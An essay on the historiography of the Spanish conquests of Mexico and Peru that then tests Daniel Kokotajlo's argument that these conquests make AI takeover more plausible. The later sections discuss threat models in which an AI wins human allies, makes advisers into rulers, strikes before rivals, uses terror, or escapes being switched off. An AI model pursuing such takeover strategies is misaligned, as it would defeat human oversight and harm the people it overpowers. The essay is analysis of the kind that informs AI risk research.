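### Indigenous sources have interests too

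Tlaxcalan painters left out the fighting of 1519, and Xochimilco's lords denied having resisted Cortés. The better historians in the school accept that indigenous writers could be as selective as Spanish ones, and Rinke openly questions the motives of all his sources in his narrative. This answers the objection that the method overlooks bias in indigenous sources.

It still applies to some of the school's boldest statements. According to the abstract of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. That view suited the Tlaxcalans and Huejotzinca when they petitioned the king, but the Tlatelolca described Spaniards murdering dancers and searching women for gold. Native people did not share a single view, and "civil war" suggests one nation where there had been many separate states.

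Restall's claim that fewer than one in a hundred of the besiegers were Spanish is also less certain than he suggests. About 900 Spaniards began the siege. They would have made up 3.6 per cent of the army with the roughly 24,000 allies Díaz reports, 1.2 per cent with the 75,000 Cortés gives for the start of the siege, and 0.6 per cent with the 150,000 he gives for the end. The claim therefore relies on the largest estimates by conquistadors, whom Restall distrusts on almost everything else. His main point survives, because the Spaniards were a small minority on any of these figures.

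The New Philology can't fully solve the problem of biased sources. *Nahuatl scholarship* (Swanton 2006), an admiring comment on Lockhart's school, puts the selection of sources first among the things the school should expand. Wills and censuses are the least self-serving documents, but they mostly describe life decades after the war. Very few comparable papers survive in Quechua, so historians of Peru lack much of the evidence that changed how historians write about Mexico.

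### Cervantes and the conquistadors' agency

Fernando Cervantes, a Mexican historian at the University of Bristol, thinks the reaction against the conquistadors has gone too far. In *Conquistadores* he tries to reconstruct their late medieval religious world. The Spectator Australia's *A fatal clash of civilisations* (2020) summarises his view that calling them violent exploiters oversimplifies the period. He does not deny their cruelty, and he covers their indigenous allies and indigenous resistance. He also warns against blaming all of Latin America's present troubles on a few hundred sixteenth-century Iberians, since nineteenth-century liberal reforms did great harm to indigenous communities.

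Restall, in *Apocalypse Then?*, compares Cervantes's book to a defence of the conquests by the veteran conquistador Bernardo de Vargas Machuca, and considers it an apologia. That describes the book's purpose but doesn't refute its argument. Dyck more specifically criticises Cervantes's conclusion that the conquistadors transformed European conceptions of the world "more or less through their own agency", asking about the allies, guides, interpreters, porters and enslaved Africans who made this possible.

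Cervantes's sentence is about ideas in Europe, where the conquistadors' letters and books had a large influence, and it would be unfair to read it as a claim that they won the wars alone. Dyck's question still needs an answer, because without their allies the conquistadors would have had far less to write about. Cervantes makes a good case that historians should understand what the conquistadors believed, but that case doesn't support the claim that they succeeded by themselves.

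### If the allies won, why did Spain rule?

Restall argues that Spain took over gradually, not in 1521. In his account, the people of Texcoco and other former subjects partly revived the Aztec empire, which turned into New Spain over several decades. This corrects the date of the takeover but doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up in power and the Tlaxcalans did not.

The allies agreed on destroying Tenochtitlan but on little else, and afterwards each altepetl dealt with the Spaniards separately. When Huejotzingo criticized Tlaxcala in its letter to Philip II, it was asking the king to judge between them and so accepting his authority. Epidemics killed the allies as well as the Mexica, with devastating new outbreaks in 1545 and 1576, while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

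The Spaniards also left much of local government in place, as the Aztecs had. Lockhart's documents show altepetl governing themselves under their own nobles long after the war, so fairly few Spaniards could collect tribute through them. The Spaniards could also send one people against another. When the peoples of the north-west rose in the Mixtón War of 1540–1542, Viceroy Mendoza defeated them with an army made up largely of Nahuas, including Tlaxcalans and Mexica.

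These causes fit the evidence, but historians have not settled how much each one mattered. They also make it hard to call the Spanish role secondary. Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for generations without taking their city. Two years after Cortés arrived, the city fell to a coalition that no indigenous ruler had been able to assemble. Indigenous allies did most of the fighting, but each could deal with the Spaniards more easily than with the other allies.

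## Which claims behind the AI takeover analogy survive

Writers on artificial intelligence have been more interested in how the conquests ended than in who did the fighting. They see a few outsiders who came to rule millions of people, and they ask whether an AI system could do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the argument at greatest length in 2020, in an essay and then a talk.

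### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering a common argument against worrying about AI takeover, that an AI starting out in a laboratory with very little money or power would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He looked for small groups that had conquered far larger societies without such an advantage. Cortés and Pizarro were his first two examples. He predicted that the same period would contain others, searched, and found Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

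From these cases Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

1. It has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better than its opponents', but not that much better.
3. It knows very little about the world when the conquest begins.
4. It is disunited.

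He inferred that an AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think. He was cautious about this, writing that he was not a historian, that he had not investigated the cases in detail, and that they don't "prove anything about AI", even if they are suggestive. The claim is also modest, since one genuine case is enough to show that something is occasionally possible.

Readers objected that he had neglected disease, and he added a caveat: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew it, writing that after reading "three giant history books" he had found his original claims correct.

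When a reader asked which books, Kokotajlo named *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, *1493*, and a history of the Portuguese whose title he was no longer sure of. The first is almost certainly Prescott's two histories, which publishers have long sold in one volume. Prescott's main sources for Mexico were Gómara and Díaz, so anyone who checks a short summary of the war against Prescott is largely checking the conquistadors' story against itself. *1493* and its companion *1491*, which Kokotajlo also read, are by the journalist Charles Mann and draw on modern research, but the confirmation is still much weaker than "three histories" suggests.

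### Two versions of the argument

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, the conqueror offers a better Schelling point than his rivals, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. The conqueror beats one rival at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. In the discussion afterwards, Kokotajlo said that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was indigenous.

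That is a different argument from the one most people take from the story, in which a tiny group wins battles against enormous odds more or less by itself. The essay contains both this lone-force version and a coalition version, in which the group only has to end up on top of an alliance where other people do most of the fighting.

Kokotajlo wrote there that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops, which sounds like the lone-force version. But his figures for the siege were 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors. On those figures, Cortés's side might have been outnumbered almost four to one, or it might have had two and a half times as many men. Nobody counted either army, but both ratios are far from the thousand to one at the landing.

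### The claims, one by one

| Claim | Earliest source | Result | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés began with about 500 men | Letters from his company, 1519–1520 | Passes for the soldiers; the fleet carried about 850 people, and some 1,900 to 2,500 Spaniards came in all | The force was small, but it was not a fixed 500 |
| He beat forces 5 to 50 times larger | Second Letter, 1520 | Unproven; he was outnumbered, but nobody counted the enemy | Leaves the lone-force version without a reliable ratio |
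| He destroyed his ships to prevent retreat | His envoys' testimony, April 1520, which gives a different reason | Passes that the ships were put out of use; the motive and the decision are disputed | Hardly any |
| He ruled through a captive emperor | Second Letter, 1520 | Captivity at some point is likely; months of rule through Moctezuma are doubtful | Removes a shortcut to power in Mexico |
| Spanish cunning won the allies | Second Letter, 1520 | Fails in part; the alliances were real, but local leaders often made them for their own ends | Supports the coalition version and changes its explanation |
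| People took the Spaniards for gods | Motolinía, about 1541 | Fails as a story about Quetzalcoatl; some Nahuas probably thought the strangers had dangerous powers | None, since Kokotajlo rejects it |
| The conquest of Mexico took two years | Third Letter, 1522 | Fails; Tenochtitlan fell in that time, but much of the country did not | Takes "quickly" out of both versions |
| 168 men took the Inca empire | Ransom roll, 1533, for the number | The number passes; the claim fails, because the war drew in thousands of others and lasted until 1572 | Removes the best example of a lone force |

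Kokotajlo gave the ratio of 5 to 50 enemies per Spaniard in a reply to a critic, when he was partway through his reading. He counted seven pitched battles that Cortés had won before reaching Tenochtitlan. For 500 men, the ratio implies enemy forces of 2,500 to 25,000, well below even Díaz's figures for Tlaxcala, so Kokotajlo was not simply repeating the chroniclers. But the figure of 500 leaves out Cortés's indigenous allies. He had at least 700 with him when he burned villages in Tlaxcala, and including them reduces odds of 50 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

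Those are still long odds, but Tlaxcala made peace with Cortés and was not conquered. In the same reply, Kokotajlo conceded that a determined assault of several days would have destroyed the Spaniards, and he thought skilful and lucky diplomacy had saved them.

Peru offers a better example of a captive emperor. Pizarro certainly held Atahualpa, and Atahualpa's orders brought in the ransom. The Spaniards gained several months of safety and a great deal of gold, but they were still fighting for the empire after they had killed him.

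A reader of the talk traced the claim that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods to Gómara, but Motolinía had made it about eleven years earlier. The same reader thought there was much stronger evidence that the Mexica spoke of awaiting the return of their rightful rulers, because Cortés, Díaz and the Florentine Codex all agree on it. But Díaz and the Florentine Codex came later than Cortés's letter, and neither is independent support for it.

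Kokotajlo wrote that the conquests were more or less completed without support from home, and that Cortés's troops were cut off from resupply. This claim is rarely questioned, but it matters more than the ships. He is right that the Spanish state was not fighting the war, but private ships kept bringing men and supplies, and Narváez's army became the largest reinforcement. Because Cortés's force could lose most of its men and replace them from overseas, it is a poor model for an AI without outside support.

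### What is left of the lone force

Small groups of Spaniards did beat much larger forces, especially with horses on open ground, so that part of the lone-force version holds up. The later cavalry battles in Peru are better evidence for this than the ambush at Cajamarca. Their advantage in battle kept the Spaniards alive long enough for other people to want them as allies.

It also had limits, which Manco's commanders soon found. Spaniards did not take and hold an empire by themselves in either war, so neither war is a precedent for a tiny force overpowering everyone else.

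Critics on the forum also disputed the premise that Spanish technology was only somewhat better. One quoted a military historian who thought armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations alone would probably have been enough to win. Another pointed out that obsidian blades shattered against steel. If they are right, the second of the four handicaps disappears, and we can learn little from the conquests about an AI that is only slightly ahead.

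Kokotajlo replied that he was describing how the advantage would have looked on paper beforehand. Both armies consisted mainly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and no one would have predicted the result from a list of their equipment. This is a fair point about forecasting, though it is not evidence that the advantage was small. It also applies to AI, since people may underestimate what somewhat better drones or software can do.

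The Spaniards' metal armour, at least, was not decisive. Kokotajlo noted that many of them gave it up for Mexica cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo argued that equipment was not the whole explanation by asking readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubted that they would have taken over Mexico. The closest historical case is the Inca war that began in 1536, in which Manco's side used captured horses and had prisoners make gunpowder but still failed to drive the Spaniards out. This gives his argument a little support, though the Incas had few horses and little time to practise. The 500 warriors would also have lacked the ships from Cuba, which may matter more than any difference in cunning.

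### What is left of the coalition

The coalition version holds up much better. A few hundred Spaniards joined a war between much larger powers, and their side won. Within a few decades, the Spanish king ruled both the Mexica and the peoples who had helped defeat them. This counts against the assumption that a faction must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. The Spaniards did not have to be strong enough to beat the Mexica on their own, because they fought as part of a coalition that was.

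The revised history changes the explanation for why local people joined the conquistadors, though. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors knew from experience how to persuade them. Experience certainly helped, but Tlaxcala had been at war with the Mexica for generations, and the lords of Quauhquechollan approached Cortés themselves. The Spanish did not have to be very cunning to recruit people who already wanted help against the Mexica.

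Kokotajlo also asked why no ambitious local ruler came out on top by exploiting the Spaniards' divisions. Local rulers did try. Manco took in fugitives from Almagro's defeated party, who later murdered him. The Tlaxcalans and the Kaqchikels also used the Spaniards against old enemies. Factors such as epidemics and the allies' distrust of one another then kept the Spaniards in power, and these did not require a master plan.

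In the scenario closest to this history, which Kokotajlo himself sketched, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Whether this could happen depends partly on whether rival human groups would find it easier to deal with an AI than with each other, and partly on whether they could switch the AI off. The comparison is less alarming on the second point, because an AI's human allies might well control the buildings and electricity it ran on, whereas no one in Tlaxcala could reach Seville.

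### Was it a conquest at all?

A critic who recommended Restall's work argued that the Europeans didn't conquer these places, and that calling Cortés a conqueror means accepting his propaganda. Kokotajlo answered that by such a standard Alexander never conquered Persia. He wrote that the "window of opportunity", the time people have before they can no longer throw the newcomers out, mattered most for his purposes. He dated the conquest to the point after which nobody could prevent its worst effects, even if those effects came a century later.

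This is his best reply, and it helps in rereading the chronology. He thought people had too little time to learn the invaders' tactics and unite against them. In Peru there was still time in 1536, when Manco besieged Cuzco, and by then his commanders had learned a good deal. In central Mexico, about a thousand Spaniards stood among tens of thousands of armed allies in August 1521. The allies could probably have destroyed them, but they did not unite to do it, and twenty years later Nahua soldiers were putting down the Mixtón rising for the viceroy. People had years to act but lacked agreement among themselves, and it is hard to name the date when it became too late.

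### Disease and failed expeditions

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers whose criticism led to the withdrawn caveat, argued that epidemics had destroyed these societies and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. If so, the lesson for AI would concern engineered pandemics, not small groups with modest advantages. Kokotajlo made three replies:

- Disease played no part in Afonso's victories.
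- Even if an epidemic had killed 90 per cent of the people, the Spaniards would have faced a society a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand.
- Smallpox reached the Mexica only after Cortés had already won his main allies.

Barnett rejected the arithmetic because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people is likely to collapse rather than continue at a tenth of its strength. The ratio is also a poor guide to war because it compares soldiers with whole populations, including children and the Spaniards' own allies.

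The reply about timing is correct for Mexico. Tlaxcala allied with Cortés in September 1519, a year before the epidemic in the basin, so smallpox cannot explain how he got that far, though it weakened the defenders before the siege of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, disease arrived before the Spaniards and probably set off the civil war. Atahualpa's generals had only just won that war when Pizarro arrived, whereas Kokotajlo supposed that the worst disorder had passed by then.

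He should therefore have kept his caveat, at least for Peru. For Mexico, a better caveat would be "where neighbours are already at war". As he argued himself, neither would weaken his argument much, because civil wars and ordinary wars are common.

Failed expeditions are a harder problem for the analogy. The essay says that the conquistadors had few successes but not many failures either. In the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Elsewhere he guessed that there were one or two failures for every success of similar size, which would put an expedition's chance of success between one in three and one in two. Nobody in the discussion listed the failures. A list would have to include Hernández de Córdoba, whom the Maya beat in 1517, Juan Ponce de León, who died after a fight in Florida in 1521, and Narváez, who lost almost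 everyone there in 1528.

Kokotajlo answered that the two largest empires both fell at the first attempt, but that depends on what counts as an attempt, since Pizarro had turned back from two earlier voyages. Afonso's case doesn't settle the matter either. Finding him was a successful prediction of a sort, but a search for conquerors will miss the men who failed. Barnett also objected that Afonso took ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

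### Later uses of the analogy

*Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* applies the coalition version to a world with several rival AIs. An AI faction that can count on human allies might strike early, before its competitors secure key resources. The essay also argues that Cortés depended heavily on terror, and that an AI unsure of winning might torture people into submission, while an overwhelmingly strong one would not need to. The history partly supports this. Cortés did use terror in Tlaxcala and Cholula, but it failed against the defenders of Tenochtitlan.

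A later essay lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong, with historical precedents for each. It returns to something close to the handful-of-heroes story, crediting modest advantages in information, coordination and violence with letting a "tiny coalition" redirect a civilisation. But the coalition at the siege of Tenochtitlan was enormous, and inside Mexico the Mexica usually had better information than Cortés. The essay also describes Pizarro as rapidly dismantling the Inca empire's command structures, although Manco could still raise an army large enough to besiege Cuzco in 1536.

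The New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says* reports a broader comparison by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He likened the dawn of misaligned superintelligence to Europeans colonising the Americas, a comparison that doesn't depend on 500 men or a captive emperor. Because colonisation took centuries and involved whole states, his comparison has stronger historical support, but it can't show that a small force could conquer a society quickly.

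In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat, who had taken up Cervantes's *Conquistadores*, compared himself to a European in 1500 trying to work out what lay across the Atlantic. Some people tell him that AI will matter about as much as the internet, others say as much as the Industrial Revolution, and others say it will end the merely human age. Europeans, he wrote, could judge reports of the New World only through "adventurers with every incentive to hype the golden possibilities".

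This use of the analogy fits the sources best, because it concerns testimony and does not depend on who won the battles. Douthat overstates how much people at home relied on the adventurers' reports. Ordinary readers had little else, but the crown could send someone to check. In 1500 a royal judge, Francisco de Bobadilla, took evidence against Columbus in Hispaniola from the settlers Columbus had governed.
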